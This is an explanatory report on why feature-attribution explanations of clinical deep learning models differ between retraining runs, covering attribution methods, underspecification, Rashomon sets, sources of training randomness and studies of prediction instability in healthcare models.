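# Why explanations of deep clinical models change when the model is retrained, and what that means for trust

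## What a feature attribution is and what changes when a model is retrained

A deep neural network that classifies chest X-rays takes the brightness of every pixel as input and returns a probability, for instance that the patient has pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). The network computes this probability using millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from looking at them why one patient's X-ray got a high probability. Feature attribution is a common way of trying to find out. It scores each pixel by how much it contributed to that one prediction, and the scores can be laid over the X-ray in colour to make a heatmap.

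If a team trains the classifier twice with the same architecture, X-rays and labels, changing only the random numbers used in training, the two networks can be equally accurate and still have different heatmaps for the same patient. *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2021) showed this for an oedema classifier with an accuracy of about 76 per cent. The attribution scores changed between versions over the lungs and heart, and in the background of the image.

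These heatmaps can help a doctor compensate for a model's weaknesses by showing which part of an image produced a recommendation, according to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). Developers use them to find faults, such as a classifier that depends on a hospital's marker in the corner of the film. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) reports that electrocardiogram (ECG) researchers use them to check that a network relies on features cardiologists recognise, and to look for new features in poorly understood diseases. A new feature found this way is worth much less if a second training run would have produced a different one.

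### The main attribution methods

A trained network $f$ takes an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and returns a prediction $f(x)$. An attribution is a list of $n$ numbers, each giving the contribution of one $x_i$ to that prediction. Many methods measure these contributions against a neutral reference input $x'$, such as a black image or an average patient.

The simplest method is the gradient map, which scores pixel $i$ by $|\partial f(x)/\partial x_i|$. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that this score measures how much the output moves when that pixel changes slightly. One backward pass through the network yields all the scores, but the maps tend to look like static. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) describes the gradient maps of ordinary networks as barely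 related to the image, and notes that a readable picture requires combining maps from many points near the input. SmoothGrad does this by making many copies of the image, adding random noise to each, and averaging their gradient maps.

Grad-CAM works on regions instead of single pixels. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, has layers of feature maps, which are coarse grids showing where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes one of these layers, normally the last, and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map. It averages each gradient over the grid to get that map's weight, then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. In DenseNet-121, the architecture of the oedema classifier, the last layer's grids have only 7 by 7 cells at the usual image size, which is why Grad-CAM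 heatmaps look like soft blobs.

Plain gradients have a defect that Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate with a network of one variable. Its output rises in step with $x$ from 0 to 1 and is flat from then on. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, all of it due to $x$, yet the gradient there is zero and so is the attribution. A pixel that has already done its work would be missing from the heatmap. Integrated gradients, the method they propose, avoids this by collecting gradients all the way from the reference input to the actual one:

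$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is a blend of the two inputs. With a black reference image, it is the X-ray at brightness $\alpha$, from fully dark at $\alpha = 0$ to normal at $\alpha = 1$. The integral averages the gradient for feature $i$ over all these blends, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the difference between the feature's value and its reference value. In the one-variable example with reference 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

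The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is the only one that meets certain reasonable requirements. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four other sets of requirements under which the method is unique within a class of methods.

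SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

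Here $S$ is a group of the other features, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The square bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ also becomes known. The fraction weights this change by the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when features are revealed one at a time in random order. The sum runs over every possible $S$.

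The formula requires the network's output with some features missing, but a network cannot run without all its inputs. Implementations commonly fill the gaps with values from a set of background patients and average the outputs, which treats the features as independent. Most published SHAP values are also estimates, because the number of feature groups doubles with every added feature, and for all but small problems the software samples some groups and estimates the rest.

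SHAP and integrated gradients can disagree on the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, with both reference values at zero and the input at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path from the reference to the input. The Shapley rule gives each variable one half, because the output stays at zero unless both variables are raised. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these results is somewhat subjective. Arends and colleagues compared 12 methods on real ECG networks and found a correlation of 0.96 between two closely related methods, but uniformly low correlations between methods from different families.

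### A worked example

A linear model is simple enough to check by hand. Take an invented risk score for patients on a ward:

$$f = 1 + 0.04 \times \text{age} + 0.5 \times \text{lactate} - 0.02 \times \text{systolic pressure}$$

The average patient on this ward scores 1.65. One older patient with high lactate and low blood pressure scores 4.2. The attributions for this patient must add up to the difference, 2.55.

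| Variable | Weight | Average patient | This patient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 0.04 | 60 | 75 | 0.60 |
| Lactate (mmol/l) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.25 |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | −0.02 | 125 | 90 | 0.70 |

Each attribution is the weight times the patient's distance from the average. Integrated gradients gives these numbers with the average patient as reference input, because the gradient of a linear model is just the weight and stays the same along the whole path. SHAP gives them too if the variables count as independent: learning the lactate value raises the expected score by 1.25 whichever other variables are already known, so the weighted average over groups is also 1.25. Lundberg and Lee state this as a general result for linear models. (They print the constant term as the model's intercept, which would be 1 here. That is right only for variables measured from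 their means. Otherwise the constant is the average prediction, 1.65.)

A plain gradient map would consist of the three weights, so it would be identical for every patient. It would rank blood pressure last, although pressure contributed more to this patient's score than age did. Attributions also depend on the choice of reference, even when the model and the patient stay the same. If the reference is a healthy 40-year-old with a lactate of 1.0 and a pressure of 120, the attributions become 1.40 for age, 1.50 for lactate and 0.60 for pressure, and age moves from last place to second.

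### What varies between training runs

Fitting a linear model like this one twice to the same records, by a standard method, should produce the same weights and therefore the same attributions. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, point out that properly trained linear classifiers reach the same solution even if their starting weights change slightly. Networks with several layers do not behave this way, and chance can enter their training at many points.

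Training begins with random weights and improves them in small steps, each computed on a small batch of examples. The order of the examples is random, so the make-up of each batch is too. Many pipelines also flip or crop images at random to get more varied examples from the same data (augmentation). Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at every step to reduce its dependence on any one of them.

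A random seed fixes these choices, but projects differ in which ones it covers. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) adapted an existing language model to a text-classification task 200 times. The seed set the order of the texts, the dropout and the starting weights of only the final classification layer, since all the other weights came from earlier training. In a clinical example, *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* used a fixed seed for starting weights, shuffling and dropout in its segmentation networks, but no fixed seed for its survival models. The paper acknowledges that the run-to-run variability of the survival results is therefore unknown.

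Hardware is a source of randomness that people forget. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can differ between runs, and because computers round after each addition, the totals differ in their last digits. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003 per cent in one such operation. Setting a random seed does not control this. In cuDNN, the software library they tested, engineers can only switch the behaviour off, which reduces speed by roughly 15 per cent. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that once every other source of randomness was removed, runs on an ordinary processor gave identical predictions, but on a graphics processor the weights diverged within 100 steps. The paper calls hardware nondeterminism unavoidable, which looks too strong given the cuDNN switch, though the switch covers only operations for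 which the library has a deterministic version.

Summers and Dinneen found that rounding errors change a retrained network about as much as different starting weights do. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a network 100 times for each source of randomness while holding the other sources fixed. Starting weights, example order, augmentation and rounding differences in cuDNN, a graphics-processor library, each produced a standard deviation in accuracy of between 0.22 and 0.25 percentage points, around a mean of about 90 per cent. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.5 to 10.7 per cent of the test pictures, whichever source had varied. Changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent had nearly the same effect as all the sources together. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, likewise found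 that altering one weight early in training reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge. CIFAR-10 contains no medical images, but Summers and Dinneen saw the same pattern in a small language model. Fixing the seeds therefore probably does very little to reduce differences between retrained models if the graphics processor remains nondeterministic.

Retraining can also mean training on different data, which is a larger change. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, refitted a published biomarker workflow on 20 resamples of its patients. Averaging the explanations gave a panel of 50 genes. The closest single refit contained 23 of them, and no gene in the panel appeared in all 20 refits. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compares glaucoma classifiers trained on different portions of an image collection.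 Disagreement in such experiments reflects both the change in patients and any training randomness the analyst left uncontrolled, and the result alone does not show how much is due to each. A hospital that updates a model with a year of new admissions faces the same ambiguity. Unless stated otherwise, retraining below means training again on the same data with only the randomness changed.

### Three kinds of instability

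The literature on unstable explanations covers at least three kinds of experiment, and readers easily mistake a result from one for evidence about another. This report is about retraining experiments, in which the input and the attribution method stay fixed and the network changes.

A second group of experiments keeps the network fixed and changes the input slightly. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows that two similar inputs with the same predicted label can receive very different explanations. This result describes how a single trained network behaves near a single input, so it could hold even if retraining always produced an identical network.

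The last possibility is that only the attribution method's random sampling changes. This is called explainer noise, and SHAP is prone to it because of the sampling described above. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit model that rejects a loan application with high confidence. Two runs of SHAP on the same model and application gave top-three lists of reasons that had none in common.

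Hwang and colleagues compared explainer noise with the effect of retraining by using one random seed to train the model and another to choose SHAP's background sample, then varying one seed while holding the other fixed. Retraining generally caused more of the disagreement on their small datasets, of 392 and 988 records, while explainer noise caused more on the two with about 45,000. The separation is imperfect because the software did not let them fully control how SHAP samples groups of features. Even so, a study that reruns SHAP with fresh samples after retraining and attributes every difference to retraining will overstate its effect, perhaps by a lot on large datasets.

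Researchers can design a study to avoid this problem. The study of the 200 language models mentioned earlier used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction score backwards through the network by fixed rules and involves no sampling. It also included only models whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and only texts to which all of them gave the same label. These choices prevented explainer noise and differences in prediction from being mistaken for differences in explanation.

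## How training runs reach different models with the same accuracy

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, which is a random sample of patients from the same source as the training data but held out from training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on such a test. Even when the architecture and data are fixed, which of these models the developer gets depends on the random seed and anything else that influences training. The test score gives the developer no reason to prefer one of them.

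The same thing happens in algebra when there are more unknowns than independent equations. D'Amour and colleagues also give an example from epidemiology, using a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with an infectious period of ten days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with a period of two days. In their simulation, parameter pairs that fitted the early cases identically predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The forecast depended on the initial value of $D$ used in the fitting.

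When a training procedure is underspecified, retrained copies of a model can each have a different fault. Another common fault occurs when the training data contain a shortcut that every good model has to use. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the label in the training images, so the best-scoring model had to use it, and retraining would probably have reproduced the fault.

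### The Rashomon set

The models that an underspecified procedure could return have a name, taken from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trace its use in this field to the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001. The Rashomon set is

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \varepsilon \}$$

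where $\mathcal{F}$ contains all models of a given kind, $L(f)$ is a model's error on held-out data, $L^*$ is the lowest error any of them achieves and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. If the best accuracy is 90 per cent and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an accuracy of at least 89 per cent.

Nobody can list the full Rashomon set for a neural network. Researchers instead train the network many times and keep the runs that perform within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, which gives an empirical Rashomon set. This contains only models that the training procedure reached, so it probably understates the variety in the full set.

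### Two lab values that carry the same information

Refitting a linear model gives the same weights only if none of its features is redundant. Redundant features create the simplest case in which equally accurate models explain the same patient differently.

Suppose a model predicts a risk score $y$ as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are lab values standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two values are identical in every training patient, which is nearly the case for haemoglobin and haematocrit, two measures of red blood cells. If the true score equals this shared value, the prediction is perfect whenever the weights sum to 1, so the weight pairs (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (3, −2) are equally accurate.

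Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the weights at each step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Half the average squared error is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = w_1 + w_2 - 1$$

The two gradients are equal, so every step changes both weights by the same amount. The sum of the weights moves towards 1, while the difference between them stays the same. Two runs that start with different values for this difference therefore end with different weights.

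| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | (0.9, −0.3) | (−0.2, 0.6) |
| Difference, start and end | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Final weights | (1.1, −0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Prediction when both values are 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Attributions for that patient | (2.2, −0.2) | (0.2, 1.8) |
| Prediction if the second value becomes 0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

The attributions are weight times value, with the average patient as the reference input. For run A, they assign the whole score to the first lab value and a slight reduction to the second, while for run B they assign nearly all of it to the second. Both are correct for their own models, since the last row of the table shows that the second value has almost no effect on run A's prediction and a very large effect on run B's. Test patients from the same source could not reveal this difference, because their two values always vary together. The values might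 not do so in a patient whose second sample the laboratory had mishandled, or at a hospital with a different assay.

The argument extends to any number of features. If $X$ is the table of training data with one row per patient, and $n$ is the number of patients, the gradient is $X^\top(Xw - y)/n$, which is a weighted sum of the rows. Training can therefore move the weights only in directions that are combinations of patients' rows. Any part of the starting weights perpendicular to all the rows has no effect on the training predictions and never changes. With a small enough step size, the weights end at

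$$w_{\text{final}} = w_{\min} + (I - P)\,w_{\text{start}}$$

Here $w_{\min}$ is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the solutions that fit the data best. $P$ is the projection onto the space that the rows span, so $(I - P)\,w_{\text{start}}$ is the leftover, the part of the starting weights that training doesn't change. In the example, $w_{\min}$ is (0.5, 0.5), and the leftovers are (0.6, −0.6) in run A and (−0.4, 0.4) in run B. A run that starts with all weights at zero has no leftover, so it ends at $w_{\min}$. D'Amour and colleagues rely on this when they treat the minimum-norm solution as the result of gradient descent. Shuffling the patients into different batches can't change the leftover either, because each batch's gradient is also a sum of patients' rows.

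When a model has more features than patients, the data always leave some combination of its weights undetermined. Combinations that the data only weakly determine matter too. If the two lab values have a correlation of 0.99, the data do determine both weights, but training learns the difference between them very slowly. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes about 20 per cent of the remaining error in their sum and 0.1 per cent of the remaining error in their difference. After 50 steps, the sum is almost exactly right, but 95 per cent of the error in the difference is still there. That error reduces accuracy so little that a developer could easily stop training at that point.

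This problem arises in practice with polygenic risk scores, which are usually linear models that predict a trait from many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants are often so strongly correlated that analysts sort them into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, choosing the variant from each cluster at random. The scores performed about equally well on British test participants from the UK Biobank, a large research database, but their performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. A score's performance in the British group hardly predicted its performance in the non-British group (rank correlation 0.135).

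### How a weight penalty gives one solution

Developers often add a penalty on large weights to the training error. With the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, the two gradients in the lab example become $w_1 + w_2 - 1 + \lambda w_1$ and $w_1 + w_2 - 1 + \lambda w_2$. They differ by $\lambda(w_1 - w_2)$, so each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the difference between the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The difference shrinks towards zero, and both weights end at $1/(2 + \lambda)$ wherever they started. For $\lambda = 0.1$ that is 0.476. The patient with both values at 2 then gets attributions of 0.95 and 0.95 in every run, and the prediction is slightly low at 1.90.

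This follows from convexity. An error function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface. Such a function has no separate valleys where training could get stuck, but it can have many lowest points, like those along the line $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The penalty curves upwards in every direction, so adding it leaves a single lowest point.

Support vector machines give repeatable results for this reason. These classifiers look for the boundary that separates two groups of patients by the widest gap, and the widest gap corresponds to the smallest weights, so the penalty is part of the method. Two runs on the same data should find the same boundary if both converge, but a run can stop before it converges. With a penalty of 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, for example, 37 per cent of the initial difference between the lab weights remains after 1,000 steps.

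### Why networks keep many solutions

A neural network multiplies weights in one layer by weights in the next, which makes its loss non-convex. The smallest example is a model that predicts $a \times b \times x$ when the right answer is $x$. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect, but their midpoint, (0, 0), predicts zero for every patient. A weight penalty is the same for both solutions because their weights have the same magnitudes.

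These two solutions are the same function of $x$, so switching from one to the other on retraining would leave the model's predictions and attributions unchanged. The same is true when two units in a hidden layer swap places. Large networks also have solutions that differ as functions, agreeing closely on typical patients and disagreeing on others. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) suggested that runs with different seeds can reach different solutions because they start from different weights and the random batches lead them along different paths across the error surface. Each run can end in a different local minimum, a point where any small change to the weights increases the error.

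In a theoretical analysis, D'Amour and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer of random weights that never change. Training sets only the output layer, using the minimum-norm solution, so there is no leftover of the kind described above. In the limit of very large networks, two models with different random hidden layers still have indistinguishable test error, but their predictions are about as unrelated as that error permits. A small shift in the inputs, designed against one of the models, roughly tripled its error and barely affected the other's. The data were synthetic and the shift was a worst case, so the result proves that such differences can exist, but not that ordinary patients would expose them.

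### Which random choices matter most

To test starting weights, batch order and dropout separately, Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks in which only one of these varied. They also trained pools in which all three varied. They used small fully connected networks for three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and simulated waveforms) and a convolutional network for two sets of small images. None of the data were clinical, and the paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

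On the tabular data, varying the starting weights had the largest effect. For the spoken letters, it produced a standard deviation in accuracy of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for varying batch order or dropout. The study also measured ambiguity, the share of test cases on which at least two networks in the empirical Rashomon set predict different classes. Ambiguity was highest in the pools with varied starting weights, and varying everything at once gave nearly the same result as varying the starting weights alone. Feature attributions generally agreed least in these pools, even between networks that predicted the same class.

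The pools with varied starting weights often had the smallest Rashomon sets, because their accuracy varied more and fewer networks came close to the best one. Adding models to a set can raise its ambiguity but never lower it, yet the larger sets from varying batch order and dropout showed less disagreement. The number of equally good models is therefore a poor guide to how much they differ.

The lab example may explain part of the pattern, since the starting weights could change the leftover there but batch order could not. But all the models in the batch-order and dropout pools began from the same starting weights, and another set might have given somewhat different results.

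On the pictures, the three sources differed much less, which agrees with what Summers and Dinneen found on CIFAR-10. Ambiguity on those pictures reached about 50 per cent, far above the disagreement that Summers and Dinneen reported. But their measure compares two networks at a time, while a picture counts as ambiguous if any two networks in a set of up to 100 disagree on it. Apicella and colleagues used different architectures for tables and pictures, so their study cannot show whether the type of data or the architecture caused the contrast.

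### Individual predictions change too

Predictions for individual patients can also change between training runs while accuracy stays the same. Madhyastha and Jain trained text classifiers, including two for hospital notes about diabetes and anaemia, with ten random seeds each. They found that the predicted probabilities varied most when they were close to 0.5. This is partly because networks compute a score on the log-odds scale and convert it to a probability, and the same change in score changes the probability most near 0.5. An increase of 0.5 in the log-odds raises a risk of 50 per cent to 62 per cent, but a risk of 5 per cent only to 8 per cent.

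Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) ran a larger clinical experiment in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*. They used records of about 1.6 million people from Stanford's hospital system to predict emergency admissions within 30 days. One task covered admissions for any cause, and the other three covered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), diabetes and heart failure. For each task, they trained ten networks and ten logistic regressions on identical data with different random seeds. They compared how each pair of runs ranked the patients using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

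| Task | Network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| All emergencies | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| COPD | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Diabetes | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Heart failure | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.59 means that two runs of the network rank about one in five pairs of patients in opposite orders, compared with about one in twenty for logistic regression on the same task. The diabetes data contained only 701 admissions in about five million monthly predictions. The two models were also not equally good on this task, since the network was less accurate on the measure the paper considers more informative for rare events. COPD is an exception, because the network's rankings were slightly more stable than those of logistic regression, but this advantage disappeared when the analysis gave more weight to the highest-risk patients.

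These rankings matter when a hospital uses them to allocate a scarce resource. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues imagined a care manager who can contact only the highest-risk patients each month. For all four tasks and every list length, the networks' lists overlapped less between runs than logistic regression's did, and short lists were affected most. In the all-emergencies task, the share of women among the top 30 patients varied by about 10 percentage points across the ten networks.

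### Separating the seed from the sample

To measure the effects of a new seed and of new training data separately, Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained each model 100 times on fixed data with new seeds, and another 100 times with a new training sample for every run. For each patient they calculated two quantities. The first is the interval width, the range containing the central 95 per cent of that patient's predicted risks:

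$$\text{width}(x) = Q_{0.975} - Q_{0.025}$$

where $Q_{0.975}$ and $Q_{0.025}$ are the values below which 97.5 and 2.5 per cent of the predictions fall. The second is the decision flip rate, the proportion of pairs of models that put the patient on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. If $k$ of $B$ models place the patient above the threshold, the rate is

$$\text{flip rate}(x) = \frac{2k(B - k)}{B(B - 1)}$$

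If ten of 100 models disagree with the rest, the rate is 0.18. Its maximum is only about 0.5, when the models split evenly.

The simulation had five predictors, two of which were pure noise, and a threshold near 53 per cent. With 5,000 training patients, every model averaged between 74.0 and 74.3 per cent accuracy. The table gives average interval widths, in percentage points, for patients whose true risk was between 40 and 50 per cent.

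| Model | 500 patients, new seed only | 500 patients, new sample | 5,000 patients, new seed only | 5,000 patients, new sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic fitting | 0.0 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Logistic regression, stochastic gradient descent | 8.3 | 24.0 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 10.7 | 38.9 | 6.9 | 12.8 |
| Network, two hidden layers | 13.7 | 49.1 | 9.3 | 15.4 |

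Miller and Blume's figures only partly support their conclusion that, for flexible networks, the seed causes about as much instability as a new sample. For the two-layer network, the seed-only width was 28 per cent of the new-sample width with 500 patients and 60 per cent with 5,000. As the data grew, the effect of the sample fell steeply and that of the seed much less, so the seed could matter relatively more for models trained on large datasets.

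The two versions of logistic regression in the table are convex and have a weight penalty, so each has a single best solution. Deterministic fitting found it every time, but stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small random batches, did not. It was presumably still making random steps around the solution when training ended. With 5,000 patients, logistic regression trained this way had wider seed-only intervals than either network. Some of the instability attributed to the flexibility of networks may therefore come from how they are trained. This would also explain why the Stanford logistic regressions, which were trained on random batches, did not repeat exactly.

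Wide intervals led to changed decisions only near the threshold. With 5,000 patients and only the seed changing, the two-layer network's average flip rate was 0.11 for true risks between 50 and 60 per cent, and almost zero for risks below 40 or above 60 per cent. New samples raised the rate between 50 and 60 per cent to 0.17.

Miller and Blume repeated the experiment on GUSTO-I, a trial of treatments for heart attack in which 7 per cent of patients died within 30 days. The networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression, both with new seeds and with new samples. The variation was greatest for high-risk patients, whose risk was far above the treatment threshold of about 7 per cent, and therefore much of it did not change treatment decisions. A doctor might still lose confidence in a model whose estimate of a patient's risk of death changed a lot after retraining,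 even if the recommended treatment stayed the same.

Changing the type of model can have larger effects than changing the seed. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) used the same six predictors to fit five kinds of model to data from 6,087 patients with a suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. The models' AUCs, which measure how well a model ranks patients with the disease above those without it, were between 0.81 and 0.84. For one patient, the estimated risk was 1.1 per cent from ordinary logistic regression, 1.2 per cent from a neural network, 2.8 per cent from penalised logistic regression and 10 per cent from a support vector machine. Doctors commonly use a threshold of 2 per cent, so the choice of model would have determined whether this patient counted as high risk.

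This is evidence of how models with similar AUCs differ, but it does not show what retraining any one of them would do. Yusufujiang and colleagues also tested the models on the patients used to develop them, and some of the disagreement between models was error. The support vector machine and the random forest were poorly calibrated, so their predicted risks did not match the observed frequency of clots. The network was also poorly calibrated at low risks, although the paper rates its calibration as good. About 5 per cent of the patients it placed below the 2 per cent threshold had a clot.

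### Models that depend on different information

Two models can also make similar predictions on the test set but react differently when the inputs change, as the two lab models did when the second value became 0. D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences in a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent networks, which process a patient's record step by step. The versions' test scores ranged only from 34.59 to 36.61 on a measure of precision and recall with a maximum of 100.

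The records contain signs of the disease and traces of hospital routine. Staff usually measure creatinine, the blood test that defines kidney injury, in the morning. Tests at other hours often mean that someone is already worried about the patient. The researchers shifted the time of day in the test records and, in a second version, also removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the 15 models differed more from one another.

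Two networks of the same type differed only in their seed, yet one was far more sensitive to the altered records than the other. The alterations pushed some of each model's predictions across its decision threshold, mostly for different patients or at different times in the two models. The seed had therefore affected how much each model depended on hospital routine. A version trained without the time information scored just as well on the ordinary test, so this dependence was not necessary for that score.

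The same paper found weaker signs of this in medical images. Ten classifiers of diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting weights for their final stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Ten skin-condition classifiers varied in accuracy between skin types, but sampling noise could explain most of that variation, except possibly for one skin type.

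## How attribution methods turn model differences into different explanations

The kidney-injury networks had nearly the same test scores but reacted differently when the researchers altered the records. Attribution methods also alter the input, or calculate how the output would change if the input were altered, so their explanations can differ between two models that score about the same on the test set. How much the explanations differ depends partly on the method.

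### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input, whatever their weights. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires such networks to have the same attributions. If $A(f, x, x')$ is the list of attributions for model $f$ at input $x$ with reference input $x'$, the axiom is

$$f(z) = g(z)\ \text{for every possible } z \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A(f, x, x') = A(g, x, x')\ \text{for every } x \text{ and } x'$$

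Gradients, integrated gradients and exact SHAP values depend on the function a network computes, not on how the network computes it. Layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM also depend on the network's internals. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the layers, using ratios of finite differences in place of gradients. The chain rule makes a gradient the same however the network breaks up the calculation, but it does not hold for these ratios. Grad-CAM uses one layer's feature maps. DenseNet-121 averages each final map over its grid before classifying, so moving a map's values to other cells would change the heatmap but not the prediction. With these two methods, a retrained network could in principle compute exactly the same function as before and still get a different explanation.

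The axiom does not guarantee that ordinary retrained models will have the same attributions, whichever attribution method the developer uses. It applies only to models that agree exactly on every possible input, including images of pure static and blood pressures that no living patient has. Retrained models agree only approximately, and only on data like the test set. The axiom also doesn't guarantee that nearly equal models will have nearly equal attributions. The two models that divided their weight differently between identical lab values agreed on every training patient but not on every possible input, so their different attributions did not violate the axiom.

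### Why close outputs do not mean close gradients

Suppose a model predicts $f(x) = x$ for inputs between 0 and 1, and a second model adds a small ripple:

$$g(x) = x + 0.01\sin(500x), \qquad g'(x) = 1 + 5\cos(500x)$$

A sine stays between −1 and 1, so the two outputs never differ by more than 0.01. But the slope of $f$ is 1 everywhere, while the ripple makes the slope of $g$ vary between −4 and 6, and it is negative over about 44 per cent of the range. For patients in that part of the range, a slightly higher $x$ raises the prediction of $f$ and lowers that of $g$.

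Adding a ripple of height $\varepsilon$ and frequency $\omega$ to a model changes its output by at most $\varepsilon$ but its slope by up to $\varepsilon\omega$. Since $\omega$ can be arbitrarily large, two models with similar outputs can have very different slopes unless the difference between them is smooth. If that difference never exceeds $\varepsilon$ anywhere, and its second derivative never exceeds $K$, a classical inequality limits the difference in slope to $\sqrt{2\varepsilon K}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $K = 1$, the limit is 0.14. A ripple of the same height with $\omega = 500$ has a $K$ of 2,500 and changes the slope by up to 5. Many networks use ReLU units, which make the output piecewise linear, so the slope jumps where two pieces meet. No finite $K$ exists for these networks, so the inequality doesn't limit how much their slopes can differ.

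Real networks are unlikely to contain a neat sine wave. The example shows only that models with similar outputs can have very different gradients. We need experiments to find out how much the gradients of retrained networks differ.

### What integrated gradients and SHAP fix

Integrated gradients solve the problem when there is only one feature. With a reference of 0, the attribution is $x$ for $f$ and $x + 0.01\sin(500x)$ for $g$. These differ by at most 0.01 because the steep rises and falls in $g$ cancel along the path.

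With several features, completeness guarantees that the two models' attributions are similar only in total. If the models' predictions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ both for the patient and at the reference input, their totals differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. But models that agree on test patients may still disagree at a reference such as a black image. SHAP is safer here because its total is the patient's prediction minus the average prediction for real background patients.

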